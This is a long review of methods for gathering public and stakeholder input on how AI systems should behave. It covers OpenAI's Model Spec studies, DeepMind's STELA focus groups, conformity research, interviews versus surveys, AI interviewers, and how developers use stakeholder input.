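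The dataset has a full version and a core version, which usually keeps four compatible criteria per prompt. One prompt is about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. In the full version, one criterion with a positive average rating is that the model should avoid moral or religious commentary unless asked, and another is that it should include relevant Islamic context. The core version leaves out both. Such omissions make the core version easier to use, but they remove the disagreement that a company choosing a default would need to know about. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

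They also used the criteria to score responses. In the full version, each criterion that a response meets contributes

mean rating × ⁴√(number of raters),

and the researchers divide the total by the highest achievable score. A criterion that 16 people rate 5 on average contributes 5 × 2 = 10. So does a criterion that one participant wrote and rated 10. Participants never saw one another's additions, and people presumably like their own ideas, so one enthusiast can count as much as 16 people with moderate support.

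To test whether the scores predicted people's preferences, the researchers asked 982 people to rank responses to 140 of the prompts. Each prompt had three responses: the one participants had originally liked best, a language model's rewrite of it that added some of the criteria, and another rewrite that aimed only to be clearer and more helpful. Individual participants preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The scores matched the group's average order on about 75 per cent of pairs, so they are more useful for setting a default for everyone than for predicting what a particular user wants.

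These criteria may predict preferences as well as the Model Spec Ranker does, despite scoring 60 per cent to its 80, because three versions of one popular response are probably harder to tell apart than four responses written to reflect different opinions.

### Abstract statements and concrete responses

Participants in the 2025 study ranked four chatbot responses, so they couldn't ask for independent oversight of the company that made the chatbot. The study could hardly have produced the top three categories of 2023, however strongly its participants felt about them.

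Ranking responses is better at showing where people would draw a line. In 2023, participants gave third place to a statement that included not answering harmful questions. In 2025, many participants wanted models to write erotica and tailored political messages. The samples differed, but the same people could have given both results, because the statement leaves each voter to decide which questions are harmful. OpenAI has to decide that itself before it can write a rule.

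Concrete cases can hide other trade-offs. Participants who ranked responses to an adult's request for erotica did not have to consider children who might use the same service, a limitation OpenAI acknowledges. Choosing between statements about protecting children and respecting adults' freedom would have made participants consider the conflict, but it would not have settled how a model should respond to a user whose age it doesn't know.

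A hospital planning a chatbot could use both formats. It might ask patients to rank the statement "The chatbot never discourages anyone from seeing a doctor" against other aims, and then rank four replies to a message about mild chest pain. If patients ranked the statement first but preferred the most reassuring reply, the hospital would know which case to discuss with them before writing a rule.

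Both kinds of ranking can become outdated. In 2023, voters ranked attachment to chatbots 132nd out of 136. In October 2025, OpenAI added a top-level rule against relationships with a chatbot that undermine a user's ties to other people. Probably few of the 2023 voters had used a chatbot as a companion, so their ranking was a poor guide to how important the problem would become.

### Who decides

The company's influence on the 2025 study began with the prompts, which its researchers based on 12 parts of the Model Spec that they thought involved subjective values. Participants could add criteria for a response but could not raise a new topic. In the wiki survey, by contrast, participants wrote the five most popular statements.

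Participants could give their reasons in their own language, but they had to read English. In countries such as Japan and Chile, this requirement probably favoured people with more education or more contact with other countries, so the sample did not represent each country's population. The study covered 19 countries, but about a third of participants lived in the United States.

Using a model to interpret the rules adds another uncertainty. OpenAI gives the example that several different rankings could fit the rule that models should generally fulfil requests from any point on the spectrum of opinion. Using a different model might reveal different disagreements and so lead to different proposals. The staff who know what the rules are supposed to mean cannot check hundreds of thousands of rankings, but they could check a few hundred at random and publish how often the model was wrong.

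OpenAI did not ask participants whether the proposed rules matched what they meant, but Lehoux and colleagues showed their panel the rewritten items. OpenAI had already tried something similar in earlier pilot studies, described in its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, in which around 1,000 people reviewed proposed rules as well as model behaviour. OpenAI could also have reached the 2025 participants again, since 685 of them took part in the test of the CoVal scores. This is probably the easiest weakness to fix, with a short second questionnaire that shows people each proposal and any objection to it.

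OpenAI kept the final decision mainly because the rankings recorded individual preferences about single prompts. Its reviewers also considered safety policy, product changes already under way, whether models could reliably infer a user's intent, and whether a permissive rule could enable mass manipulation. The concern about single prompts is strongest for tailored political content, where a message that may seem helpful to the person ranking it could distort an election if millions like it were sent. Participants did not have to consider that risk, so their answers aren't evidence that they would accept it.

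However, the argument also supports giving participants the missing information and asking them again. OpenAI has its own interests in the outcome, since one stated purpose of the Model Spec is to protect the company from legal and reputational harm.

OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt a proposal if it would change a higher-authority rule. Public input therefore has the least effect on the rules that individual users cannot override. This policy is well justified for rules against severe harm, because the victims may not be users, and a majority of users should not be able to vote away other people's protection. It is less justified for a restriction that mainly affects the adults who want to lift it.

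OpenAI could keep a veto and still make its decisions easier to challenge. It has released the data from the study, so outsiders can look for rules its researchers missed. It could also publish every proposal with its level of support, the decision and the reason for it, and let an independent group review the rejections.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a revision process that remains internal. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and a broad group from across its departments approves the final text. OpenAI says it is still investing in collective alignment, its name for this research on public input. Its release notes describe four updates to the Model Spec between September 2025 and August 2026, and OpenAI credits that research only in the first.

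## Focus groups on how AI systems should behave

The people who ranked chatbot responses for OpenAI worked alone, so they couldn't ask one another what a criterion meant or point out a problem that the others had missed. Participants in a focus group can do both. *STELA* (2024), by Bergman, Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind, derived rules for chatbots from focus groups with four historically marginalised communities in the United States.

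### From sample dialogues to 38 rules

The 44 participants were 12 women, 12 Southeast Asian people, 11 African Americans and 9 Latino people. Each community had two groups of four to six people, and every group met by video for 90 minutes with a professional moderator.

To prepare the materials, the researchers asked experts to list themes of hateful or demeaning speech about each community. A language model then generated hundreds of dialogues per theme by playing both a hostile user and a chatbot. For each session, the researchers chose six to ten borderline dialogues to prompt discussion, leaving out any that were plainly harmless or plainly toxic.

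In one dialogue, a user from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship for a PhD at Berkeley. The chatbot says they are probably eligible, but when the user mentions five years of work as a software engineer, it says they no longer count as underprivileged.

Before the session, participants privately rated the appropriateness of the chatbot's replies on a seven-point scale and gave their reasons. The group then discussed each dialogue, and everyone rated it again without seeing the others' ratings. In each community's first session, the moderator also asked which themes were missing, and the researchers added those themes to the materials for the second session.

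Two researchers separately sorted the participants' remarks and turned the criticisms and suggested improvements into draft rules. They compared their lists, kept any rule that only one of them had found, and merged similar rules from different communities. Four outside experts then checked the wording against what participants had said. This left 38 rules.

The table follows one of them. Bergman and colleagues quote the remark to illustrate the concern, but do not say which remarks led to which provisional rule.

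| Stage | Content |
|---|---|
| Remark about the scholarship dialogue | The chatbot should have admitted that it could not "make a determination" and sent the user to someone who could |
| Provisional rule, Southeast Asian groups | Don't assume the user's preferences |
| Provisional rule, Latino groups | Don't make assumptions about users and their preferences |
| Provisional rule, women's groups | Don't make too many assumptions about users or what they want |
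| Final rule | Don't assume the user's identity, preferences, intentions or other qualities unless explicitly stated |

Merging made the rule stricter. The women's version objected only to "too many" assumptions, but the final version allows none. Taken literally, it would stop a chatbot from acting on indirect signs of suicidal intent, which participants in OpenAI's 2025 study wanted models to recognise. The focus group participants might have noticed this problem, but the researchers asked experts to check the rules instead.

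### How the rules differed from developers' rules

Bergman and colleagues compared their rules with the rules that developers had written for Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. The developers' rules date from 2022 and 2023, so the comparison does not describe current models. The researchers sorted all the rules into ten categories, and some rules fell into more than one. The table shows how the rules were distributed across eight of the categories.

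| Category | STELA (38 rules) | Claude (57) | Sparrow (23) | Llama 2 (11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Helpful | 19% | 5% | 17% | 7% |
| Humble | 13% | 5% | 4% | 0% |
| Factual | 11% | 2% | 8% | 7% |
| Harmless | 11% | 30% | 38% | 73% |
| Honest | 11% | 16% | 21% | 0% |
| Respects human rights | 0% | 11% | 0% | 13% |
| Defers to humanity's interests | 0% | 11% | 0% | 0% |

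Participants wanted chatbots to treat groups even-handedly, cite sources and admit uncertainty, while the developers' rules focused more on preventing harm. Bergman and colleagues link this difference to earlier findings that developers' objectives often reflect their own perspectives and their organisations' needs.

The materials probably explain part of the difference. The researchers had removed the plainly toxic dialogues, so participants had little reason to say that a chatbot must not threaten or insult people. The themes all concerned speech about the four communities, and participants discussing topics such as scholarships were unlikely to propose a rule about AI seizing power. Giving the same dialogues to a group of developers would show how much of the difference came from the choice of participants.

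The discussions did add details that a general rule would miss, such as what "helpful" would require in a particular case. In one dialogue, the chatbot attributed the small number of African Americans in technology to unequal access to computers and the internet. One participant called this "partly correct" but objected that it omitted the poorer services that states provide to Black schools. Women discussing an answer about the wage gap pointed out that it left out women who cannot or do not want to have children.

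### Rating first and talking afterwards

*Toward Cultural Alignment* (Ochieng, Ali and colleagues, August 2026) is a study of AI-generated stories about everyday life with diabetes. Its 19 participants came from five African communities (Hausa, Kikuyu, Luo, AmaXhosa and Xichangana), with two to six from each. Each story had four short passages, with a picture for every passage.

After a week of practice, participants worked alone on about 40 stories set in their own community. They highlighted words and parts of pictures that did or did not feel connected to the community, and scored each story from 0 to 100. Each community then held three discussions of about two hours, making 15 focus groups in all.

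Scoring first meant that nobody could adjust a score to match a confident speaker. It also let the researchers measure agreement before the discussions began, using the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters give identical scores. The correlation ranged from 0.81 for the Hausa participants to 0.33 for the Xichangana participants. The Xichangana participants gave almost every story a poor score (24.5 on average), which left few differences between stories for them to agree on, so the low figure does not mean that they held opposing views. The scores were not completely independent, though, because participants had already spent an hour discussing their practice ratings.

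The scores also helped the researchers plan the discussions. Each community first discussed stories its members had agreed on, then stories they had disagreed on, and finally the strongest and weakest stories overall. Without the scores, the researchers would have had to ask who disagreed, and a lone dissenter might have kept quiet.

The discussions explained the scores. One Xichangana participant said that the stories' Portuguese sounded Brazilian because it used so many gerunds. Another objected to a patient wearing a hat at a hospital appointment, which people there consider disrespectful. From such comments, the researchers identified eight ways in which stories went wrong:

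- using another community's customs, such as a Zimbabwean dish that turned up in stories about three communities elsewhere
- inventing practices, as when a story described a traditional Xhosa dance as a food
- inserting a correct detail, such as a Kikuyu name, into an otherwise generic story
- breaking social norms
- using the wrong variety of a language
- contradicting the text in the picture
- relying on stereotypes
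- leaving out the details that would tie a story to a place.

The last of these shows most clearly how discussion can reveal missing details, which participants can't highlight. Participants had marked 86 per cent of the highlighted text as connected to their community, which makes the writing look good. But in the discussions, they described some stories as generic, including one that an AmaXhosa participant said "anybody from any culture could narrate".

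The moderators' questions influenced this list. Two of the eight problems, forced insertion and omission, match their questions about whether cultural details felt "added in" and whether anything important was missing. The participants' examples show that the problems were real, but different questions might have revealed others.

Participants could change their minds during the discussions, but Ochieng and colleagues report no second set of scores. Bergman and colleagues collected ratings before and after discussion, but their article does not report how the ratings changed. So neither article shows how much discussion changed participants' judgements.

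### Finding out what people mean by a word

Discussion can also reveal that people are using one word for different things. In *CALMA*, Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked students at MIT and professionals from India to chat with an AI history tutor, label its answers and then discuss their labels. Both groups used the label "bias", but the students mainly meant how the tutor presented race and culture, while the Indian professionals mainly meant religious and colonial bias. A survey that listed "avoids bias" could have produced the same result for both groups and hidden this difference.

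The participants also debated whether factual accuracy and citations were one quality or two. Settling such questions before a vote matters because splitting an item can divide its support.

One person's comment can also remind others of something they would not have thought of alone, as Krueger and Casey (2014) explain in *Focus Groups*. If one patient mentions struggling to read a hospital chatbot's replies on an old phone, another may say that their mother relies on a neighbour to read the replies aloud. The hospital would then learn of a privacy problem that nobody had listed.

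### Conformity, status and silence

People in a group discussion may give in to one another as well as learn from each other. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after actors in the room had given a wrong answer aloud. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment in Switzerland with 210 participants and five actors per group. Participants followed the wrong answer 33 per cent of the time, or 25 per cent if they were paid for correct answers. On political questions, they conformed 38 per cent of the time.

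The experiment in *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* (Mallinson and Hatemi, 2018) was closer to a focus group. Students at Penn State University said whether the university should have fired its football coach after a child abuse scandal. Each of 34 students then discussed the question for at least half an hour with two to four people who, unknown to the student, had been told to argue the opposite view, and afterwards voted by secret ballot. A control group of 24 read the same information and arguments without meeting anyone. Of the students in discussions, 38 per cent changed their opinion, compared with 8 per cent of the control group.

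The researchers also used video recordings to judge whether students had changed their position aloud. The published percentages fit 30 students, divided as follows.

| | Changed on the secret ballot | Did not change on the ballot |
|---|---|---|
| Changed aloud | 10 | 3 |
| Did not change aloud | 3 | 14 |

A transcript would have misrepresented the final opinions of six of the 30 participants. One student told the experimenter that he agreed with the group but refused to admit it openly. Some of the other mismatches could be coding errors, since the people who watched the videos agreed only moderately with one another.

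Ten students changed their answers both aloud and on the ballot, so a secret vote does not undo the group's influence. They may have heard a good argument, or assumed that a united group must be right. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because an argument may be more persuasive in person than on paper. The sample was small and included 16 students from a pilot who had not been randomly assigned. Without those 16, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant at the usual level.

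Status adds to the pressure to conform. In *Increased Conformity to Social Hierarchy Under Public Eyes*, participants rating abstract images moved their ratings towards a higher-ranked partner's more in public than in private. A patient who joins a focus group with their own consultant may feel similar pressure.

Groups can even influence the reasons people give, which are what researchers mainly hope to learn from a focus group. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) examined people whose moral judgements became stronger when they reconsidered them. In the control condition, 4 per cent gave reasons based on conformity and 56 per cent mentioned fairness. Among those who had information about the group's views, 46 to 64 per cent gave reasons based on conformity and 20 to 23 per cent mentioned fairness.

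These experiments probably overstate what happens in an ordinary focus group, where the other members rarely unite against one person. *Scanning for satisfaction or digging for dismay?* notes that direct evidence has been scarce, so researchers have had to borrow from studies of other small groups. It also warns that the common advice to put similar people together could strengthen conformity. Bergman and colleagues followed that advice and grouped participants by community. This may have made discrimination easier to discuss, but it does not help with subjects that are sensitive within a community. For example, a patient who asks a chatbot about depression may not want to explain to neighbours why the chatbot's privacy settings matter.

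### What moderators can do

Moderators can reduce some of these problems by asking everyone to write down an answer before anyone speaks and by varying who speaks first. Speaking order matters even when nobody is trying to please the group. *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*, by Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy, used a computer model of groups discussing rankings and found that early speakers could have more influence on the outcome than later ones, even if every member was fully rational.

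Soni and colleagues suggest smaller sessions for people whose views might go unheard in a larger group. A Delphi study avoids face-to-face pressure by keeping feedback anonymous, but participants cannot question one another directly.

*Rethinking Focus Groups* (2025) introduces another alternative, Anchored Positional Responding, which uses anchoring to counter conformity and dominant speakers. The most useful test of any such format would randomly assign groups to either it or an ordinary discussion, then compare how closely participants' spoken opinions matched their private ones.

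The evidence for Deliberative Polls is stronger. In these polls, a sample of the public receives balanced information, talks in moderated small groups and completes confidential questionnaires before and after. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues examined whether members' opinions became more alike, more extreme or closer to those of socially advantaged members. Across 2,601 combinations of group and issue from 21 polls, none of these effects was routine or strong. Careful structure may therefore prevent much of the distortion seen in the laboratory.

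Organisations already use this format for AI. In October 2025, 254 people discussed proposals from a Colorado law on AI as part of Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. The lab compared their answers with those of control groups, which helps separate the effect of the discussions from changes that would have happened anyway. In November 2025, Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* brought together 503 people in India and the United States.

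### Why counting mentions does not give a ranking

Counts of how often a topic comes up in a focus group are easily mistaken for a ranking, just like the counts from Lu and colleagues' interviews. Suppose six patients discuss a hospital's chatbot. One complains about its cheerful tone eight times, and two others agree once each. Another patient says the chatbot must recognise an emergency, everyone nods, and the conversation moves on. Tone is mentioned ten times and emergencies once, although all six patients may consider emergencies far more important.

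People in focus groups talk longest about what is disputed, puzzling or entertaining, and about whatever the moderator raises. They seldom repeat a point that everyone accepts. Counting how many people mention a topic, rather than how many times it is mentioned, stops one talkative person from dominating the total, but it still assumes that people who don't mention a topic don't care about it.

Counting the rules in each category has similar problems. In Bergman and colleagues' separate lists for the four communities, the helpful category has 20 entries in total and the impartial category has 18, but in the merged list the impartial category leads by 10 to 9. The factual category falls from 14 entries to 5, partly because all four communities wanted much the same things, such as reliable citations. Merging duplicates makes a list easier to use, but it also makes widely shared concerns look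 smaller.

The formula for how much information similar panellists provide also applies to people who have just talked to one another. If opinions within each group had a correlation of 0.2 after the discussion, the 44 participants in STELA would provide about as much information as 23 people who had never met.

A private vote after the discussion avoids the problems with counting, because everyone answers the same question about the same list and has the same number of votes. The vote has to cover the items the researchers want to rank. Participants in STELA privately rated how appropriate dialogues were, not how important rules were, so their ratings could not show which rule should take priority when two conflict. Bergman and colleagues leave that question to future work.

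Before the group meets, the hospital could ask each patient to choose the three most important chatbot features from a draft list. The group would then discuss the list, clarify the wording and add anything missing, and each patient would privately choose again. The second vote would be a valid ranking of these patients' priorities after the discussion, though six people cannot represent all the hospital's patients.

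Comparing each patient's two votes would show where the discussion changed them. If support for a way to reach a human fell from five patients to two after a doctor spoke against it, the hospital should check the recording to see what the doctor said. The doctor might have given a good reason to change a vote, such as that a nurse already reads every conversation within minutes. If the doctor had only sounded sure, the first vote would be the better guide.

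## Interviews, focus groups and surveys compared on the same task

STELA used only focus groups, so it can't show whether interviews or a survey would have produced a better list of rules. Obaidi, Klünder and colleagues used all three methods for the same task in *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?* (2025). They asked employees of a large German IT consulting company what they wanted explained in the company's web-based personnel management software, which is not an AI system.

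### How the study worked

Two focus groups of six people met at the company's offices. Eighteen employees were interviewed online, and 188 gave usable answers to an online survey. Everyone followed much the same script. Participants described how they used the software, spent three minutes using it and heard a short introduction to explainability. They then named things they wanted explained, which the researchers call explanation needs.

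The study also tested the effect of showing people a list of categories, such as system behaviour, user interface, and privacy and security. One focus group and nine interviewees saw the list, with examples, before they named any needs. Everyone else first named needs without the list, then saw it and could add more.

One requirements engineer sorted the answers into categories, split any answer that contained several needs, and consulted a second engineer when unsure. A need that came up more than once within a method counted as one distinct need. The table shows the results for participants who saw the list late. A person-hour is an hour of one participant's or moderator's time.

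| | Focus group | Interviews | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 6 | 9 | 188 |
| All needs | 28 | 147 | 471 |
| Distinct needs | 27 | 133 | 364 |
| Distinct needs per participant | 4.5 | 14.8 | 1.9 |
| Distinct needs per person-hour | 4.5 | 11.5 | 9.3 |

The survey yielded the most needs, but the interviews yielded the most per participant and per hour. Matching the survey's total at the same rate per participant would have taken about 25 interviews, or somewhat more because later interviewees would increasingly have repeated earlier ones.

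Repeats made up 23 per cent of the needs in the survey and 10 per cent in the interviews. Any method produces more repeats as more people take part, so the higher share is not a weakness of surveys. Repeats also help set priorities, so counting only distinct needs discards useful information. One need came up 17 times in the survey, which suggests that it matters to more people than a need that came up once.

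### Kinds of need

Needs about the subject matter of the software were the most common with every method. They made up 41 per cent of distinct needs in the interviews, 30 per cent in the focus group and 28 per cent in the survey. The share of needs about the user interface was slightly higher in the survey (17 per cent) than in the interviews (14 per cent) or the focus group (11 per cent). The focus group's percentages mean little because each need accounts for almost four percentage points.

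Hardly anyone mentioned privacy or security without a prompt. Before participants saw the list, these topics accounted for none of the 96 distinct needs in the interviews and one of the 327 in the survey. Afterwards they accounted for three in the interviews and four in the survey. A hospital that asks patients only an open question about its AI system may hear almost nothing about privacy, but it should not conclude that patients don't care about it.

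The three methods produced 493 distinct needs, of which only 30 came from more than one method. Obaidi and colleagues conclude that the methods capture different perspectives and recommend combining them. This is sensible, but the low overlap is weak evidence for it, since even people interviewed in the same way seldom named the same needs. The interviews and the survey shared 26 needs. Two random samples of the same sizes as these two sets, drawn from a pool of about 1,900 possible needs, would share about as many. A better test would be to compare the needs named by two random halves of the survey respondents. If the halves also shared few needs, the choice of method would not explain the low overlap.

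### Showing the list early, late or not at all

Interviewees who saw the list at the start named an average of 11.7 distinct needs. Those who saw it late named 10.7 before seeing it and 14.8 in total. The researchers suggest that showing a list too early may limit people's creativity.

The late group's total could only rise, because it includes the needs they named before seeing the list. Comparing the early and late groups is more informative. Both spent about 20 minutes on the introduction and on naming needs, and the late group named 27 per cent more. But each group had only nine people, so a few talkative ones could account for much of the difference. The interviewers also asked the late group twice, with other questions in between, and a second request may produce more answers even without a list. A third group that was asked twice but never saw the list would separate the effect of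 the list from the effect of asking again.

The list of categories added 37 distinct needs in the interviews and 37 in the survey, although the survey had 21 times as many participants. An interviewer can go through the categories and wait for an answer, while a survey participant can easily click past them.

Asking the open question first is still good practice. It costs a few minutes and gives researchers a record of what people raised unprompted.

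### Whether the comparison was fair

The efficiency figures depend on whose time is counted. A hospital may have plenty of willing patients but only one trained moderator. By the session lengths in the results table, the late-list focus group produced 31 distinct needs per hour of the moderator's time and the interviews produced 23. The survey needed no moderator. However, the article's text gives longer focus groups and much shorter interviews than its table does, and by those figures the interviews produced far more needs per moderator-hour than the focus groups. Interviews produced the most needs per person-hour by either set of figures. None of these figures includes the time spent recruiting people or coding their answers.

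The survey's results look better than they should because they exclude most of the people who started it. Of those 895 people, 277 finished, and the researchers then removed 89 responses, including those from people who wrote that they had no needs. Counting all 277 would lower the average from 1.9 distinct needs per participant to 1.3. The person-hours also exclude the time that the other 618 people spent before quitting.

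The focus groups met in person while everyone else took part online, and the members of one group knew each other well. Each version of the procedure had only one group, so the result could reflect those six people as much as the method. Any group discussion can also create pressure to conform. The researchers did not measure agreement between coders or test differences for statistical significance. These problems could easily explain the gap between 11.5 and 9.3 needs per person-hour, but they are unlikely to explain why interviewees each named more than seven times as many needs as survey respondents.

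A longer list of needs is not necessarily better. Obaidi and colleagues cite earlier work on a "why-not mentality", in which people tend to say yes when asked if they want an explanation because they lose nothing by agreeing. Nobody in the study rated how important the needs were, so 133 needs from interviews could include fewer important ones than 27 from a focus group.

Aranda, Dieste and colleagues used a stricter measure in *Effect of Requirements Analyst Experience on Elicitation Effectiveness*, counting only the concepts, rules and processes that analysts elicited correctly. This requires an answer key, which researchers have when they invent the task but not when they ask real users what they want. Those users could instead rate the finished list or try a version of the software with some of the explanations added.

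The results may not carry over to AI systems. These employees knew the software from work, whereas patients asked about a diagnostic system the hospital hasn't installed yet would have to imagine using it. One person can also ask for an explanation without affecting others very much, while an appeal route affects patients, doctors and administrators differently. A focus group could show how each responds to the others' objections, which a count of distinct needs doesn't measure.

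### What earlier experiments found

In *Effectiveness of Requirements Elicitation Techniques*, Davis, Dieste and colleagues (2006) reviewed experiments and other empirical studies and also found interviews, preferably structured ones, to be among the most effective techniques. Card sorting, ranking and thinking aloud tended to do worse. The analyst's experience did not seem to matter, and intermediate representations, such as diagrams drawn during elicitation, had no significant benefit. Davis and colleagues call these findings preliminary because most of the studies had never been replicated.

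The review assessed ranking as a way of drawing out information, so its result for ranking is not evidence against using it to set priorities.

A fuller account, *Systematic review and aggregation of empirical studies on elicitation techniques* (2011), began with 564 publications and used 26, which contained 30 studies of 43 techniques. The studies were too varied for a meta-analysis, which pools the numerical results of similar experiments, so the reviewers looked at how many comparable studies reached the same conclusion. Dieste, Lopez and Ramos, in *Updating a Systematic Review about Selection of Software Requirements Elicitation Techniques*, added 13 studies and listed the evidence for each new or changed finding. In laddering, one of the techniques they cover, an analyst builds a hierarchy of concepts from a person's answers. In scaling, people rate or compare items.

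| Finding | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Structured interviews work better than unstructured ones | Four laboratory experiments |
| Interviews work better than card sorting and thinking aloud | Most comparisons in the original review |
| Laddering gathers fuller information than card sorting | Two studies in favour, one found no difference |
| Unstructured interviews are more efficient than scaling | Two studies |
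| Unstructured interviews are easier to carry out than laddering or scaling | The same two studies |
| Unstructured interviews and laddering take equally long | Withdrawn, because two of the four studies found differences in opposite directions |

Counting studies gives a small experiment as much weight as a large one and ignores the size of the effect. It also requires deciding which techniques are similar enough to count as one. For example, Dieste and colleagues treated "free elicitation" in marketing research as a kind of interview. The two studies behind the findings on scaling appeared in a marketing journal and a wood science journal, so they are indirect evidence for a hospital choosing AI safeguards.

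The evidence for structured interviews is also limited. Carrizo, Dieste and López, in *Identifying Moderator Variables Through Requirements Elicitation Experiments Limitations*, consider the four experiments too few for a meta-analysis. At least one compared ways of prompting interviewees, which is different from reading out fixed questions. The experiments support planning questions carefully but don't show that interviewers should avoid follow-ups.

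### How to run a structured interview

With the fixed script of a structured interview, differences between answers are more likely to come from the people than from the questions. The researchers first decide what they need to learn and from whom, then test the questions on a few people. It helps to begin with a concrete experience and leave general opinions until later. A hospital could ask nurses:

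1. Please describe the last time you disagreed with the system's result.
2. What did you do next?
3. What information did you need but not have?
4. What should the system do differently in a case like that?
5. Is there anything important that these questions missed?

"Would an explanation have helped?" would be a worse third question because it suggests an answer. Interviewers should ask one thing at a time, rephrase a question if someone misunderstands it, avoid showing approval or disapproval, and accept a refusal to answer. At the end they can summarise what they heard so the nurse can correct it, and ask who else they should speak to.

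Fixed questions make answers easier to compare, but HSLU's university guide *Writing process* warns that they leave no room for spontaneity and may miss relevant topics. The fifth question helps a little. A few semi-structured interviews beforehand would help more, because the hospital could add the topics that came up to the script.

Interviewers can also influence the answers. EBSCO, a reference publisher, gives the example of an interviewer who believes that women cannot give long, thoughtful answers and so questions them in a way that produces short ones. A script limits this, but interviewers still differ in tone and patience. If participants are randomly assigned to several interviewers, researchers can check whether one interviewer consistently gets different answers from the others.

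Interviews take a lot of time. They averaged 38 minutes in the study by Obaidi and colleagues, and at that length 60 interviews would take an interviewer 38 hours, not counting transcription and coding.

The hardest problem is knowledge that people cannot put into words. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse without being able to say how. Asked by an interviewer for the rule they follow, the nurse may reconstruct a plausible one that leaves out the cue that mattered. Watching the nurse at work, or going through a recent case step by step, is more likely to reveal that cue. The poor results for thinking aloud don't rule this out, because studies that count what people say can't measure knowledge they don't express.

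### Interviews conducted by AI

AI interviewers could reduce the cost of interviews. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned university students to a text chat with either a human interviewer or a small language model on a local server. The students described times they had needed help with their studies.

| | AI interviewer (20 interviews) | Human interviewer (21 interviews) |
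|---|---|---|
| Median length | 28.9 minutes | 28.3 minutes |
| Average questions answered | 31 | 14 |
| Average text per interview | 3,244 characters | 1,968 characters |
| Average text per answer | 112 characters | 150 characters |
| Specificity of answers (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Relevance of answers (1 to 5) | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Participants who skipped a question | 5 | 0 |

The AI interviewer collected 65 per cent more text, largely because it took 3 seconds to produce a question, compared with 39 for the human interviewers. Much of that advantage might disappear in a spoken interview, where nobody has to type. More text also does not mean more information. The difference in specificity was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a human advantage of 0.7 points. Seven of the AI interviews reached the limit of 44 questions, and the repeated follow-ups may be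 one reason some students skipped questions.

The human interviewers had some training but were not experts, so the study can't show how AI compares with a skilled interviewer. The researchers also discarded all four AI interviews from the first day, when the system repeated questions and, in one case, produced long passages unrelated to the interview. However, the model was tiny by 2026 standards, and a stronger one would probably do better.

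Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025), in *LLMREI*, tested GPT-4o as an interviewer for gathering software requirements. In 33 interviews, it questioned students playing the client of a hair salon or ski resort project. With the better of two sets of instructions, it drew out 61 per cent of the requirements fully and another 13 per cent partly. It made about as many mistakes as trained students had in an earlier study. But the participants had just read a description of their project, so GPT-4o only had to draw out things they could easily put into words.

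Requirements that clients leave unstated are harder to find. In *ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), seven models interviewed a simulated client about 101 website projects, and only requirements missing from the client's opening description counted. The best model found 32 per cent of them, and the models found almost no preferences about visual style. *From Chat to Interview* (2026) tries to improve such results by using experience from structured interviews to guide which questions a model asks.

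AI interviewers can also give participants ideas. The one Korn and colleagues tested suggested features such as loyalty programmes, and it supplied a scenario when one participant could not say how customers should make a booking. In a stakeholder study, the model's idea could then appear in the transcript as the stakeholder's need. Researchers should record who first raised each item, whether the interviewer is an AI or a human.

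Spoken AI interviews have further problems. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (Tirumala, Jain and colleagues, 2025) points to transcription errors, poor recognition of emotion and uneven follow-up questions, although most of the team works for a company that researches such interviewers. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) reports that human interviewers worry about missed nonverbal cues, privacy and who is accountable if a question causes harm. A patient describing a missed cancer diagnosis should be able to speak to a person. For less sensitive subjects, *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) recommends short AI interviews that participants complete on their own, as a complement to human ones.

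### Which method suits which task

The evidence supports the usual practice of holding interviews or focus groups first, then running a survey or Delphi panel. No study has compared all the methods below on all three tasks, so the table combines the available evidence with judgement.

| Method | Discovering features | Explaining why people want them | Ranking them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Fair: many people, but few needs from each | Weak: short answers and no follow-up | Strong, if the list is complete and the sample is suitable |
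| Structured interview | Good on the topics in the script | Fair: comparable answers, limited follow-up | Weak: usually too few people |
| Semi-structured interview | Strong | Strong | Weak: too few people, and questions vary |
| Focus group | Good for problems that one person's comment brings to another's mind | Strong on disagreements, but people may conform | Weak: a private vote helps, but the sample is small |
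| Delphi panel | Fair, if the first round is open | Fair: written reasons, but no direct questions between panellists | Good for a chosen panel, if the study also reports disagreement |
| AI-conducted interview | Promising with many participants, but weak on unstated needs | Fair: many follow-ups, but a risk of suggested answers | Possible, if everyone ranks the same list at the end |

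## Whether AI developers use what stakeholders tell them

A ranking has no effect unless the people building the system act on it. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) compared the aims of stakeholder involvement in published guidance with what companies do, in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*. They analysed 56 documents from 29 organisations, including governments, international bodies and campaign groups, none of them companies. They also surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten of them. Survey participants answered most questions about one system they had worked on, which made them less likely to describe good practice in general.

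### What guidance hopes for and what companies do

| Benefit expected from involving stakeholders | Organisations (of 29) | What practitioners reported |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing decisions with affected people | 26 | 11% involved stakeholders to give affected people agency |
| Understanding the setting where the system will work | 26 | 58% wanted to understand stakeholders' needs, mostly those of users and customers |
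| Anticipating risks | 22 | 52% wanted to understand concerns, but only 11% involved affected people who were not users |
| Public understanding and trust | 16 | 14% wanted to increase public trust, and 4% involved the public |
| Public scrutiny and monitoring | 15 | Outside risk assessors took part in 17% of projects in regulated industries and 2% elsewhere |

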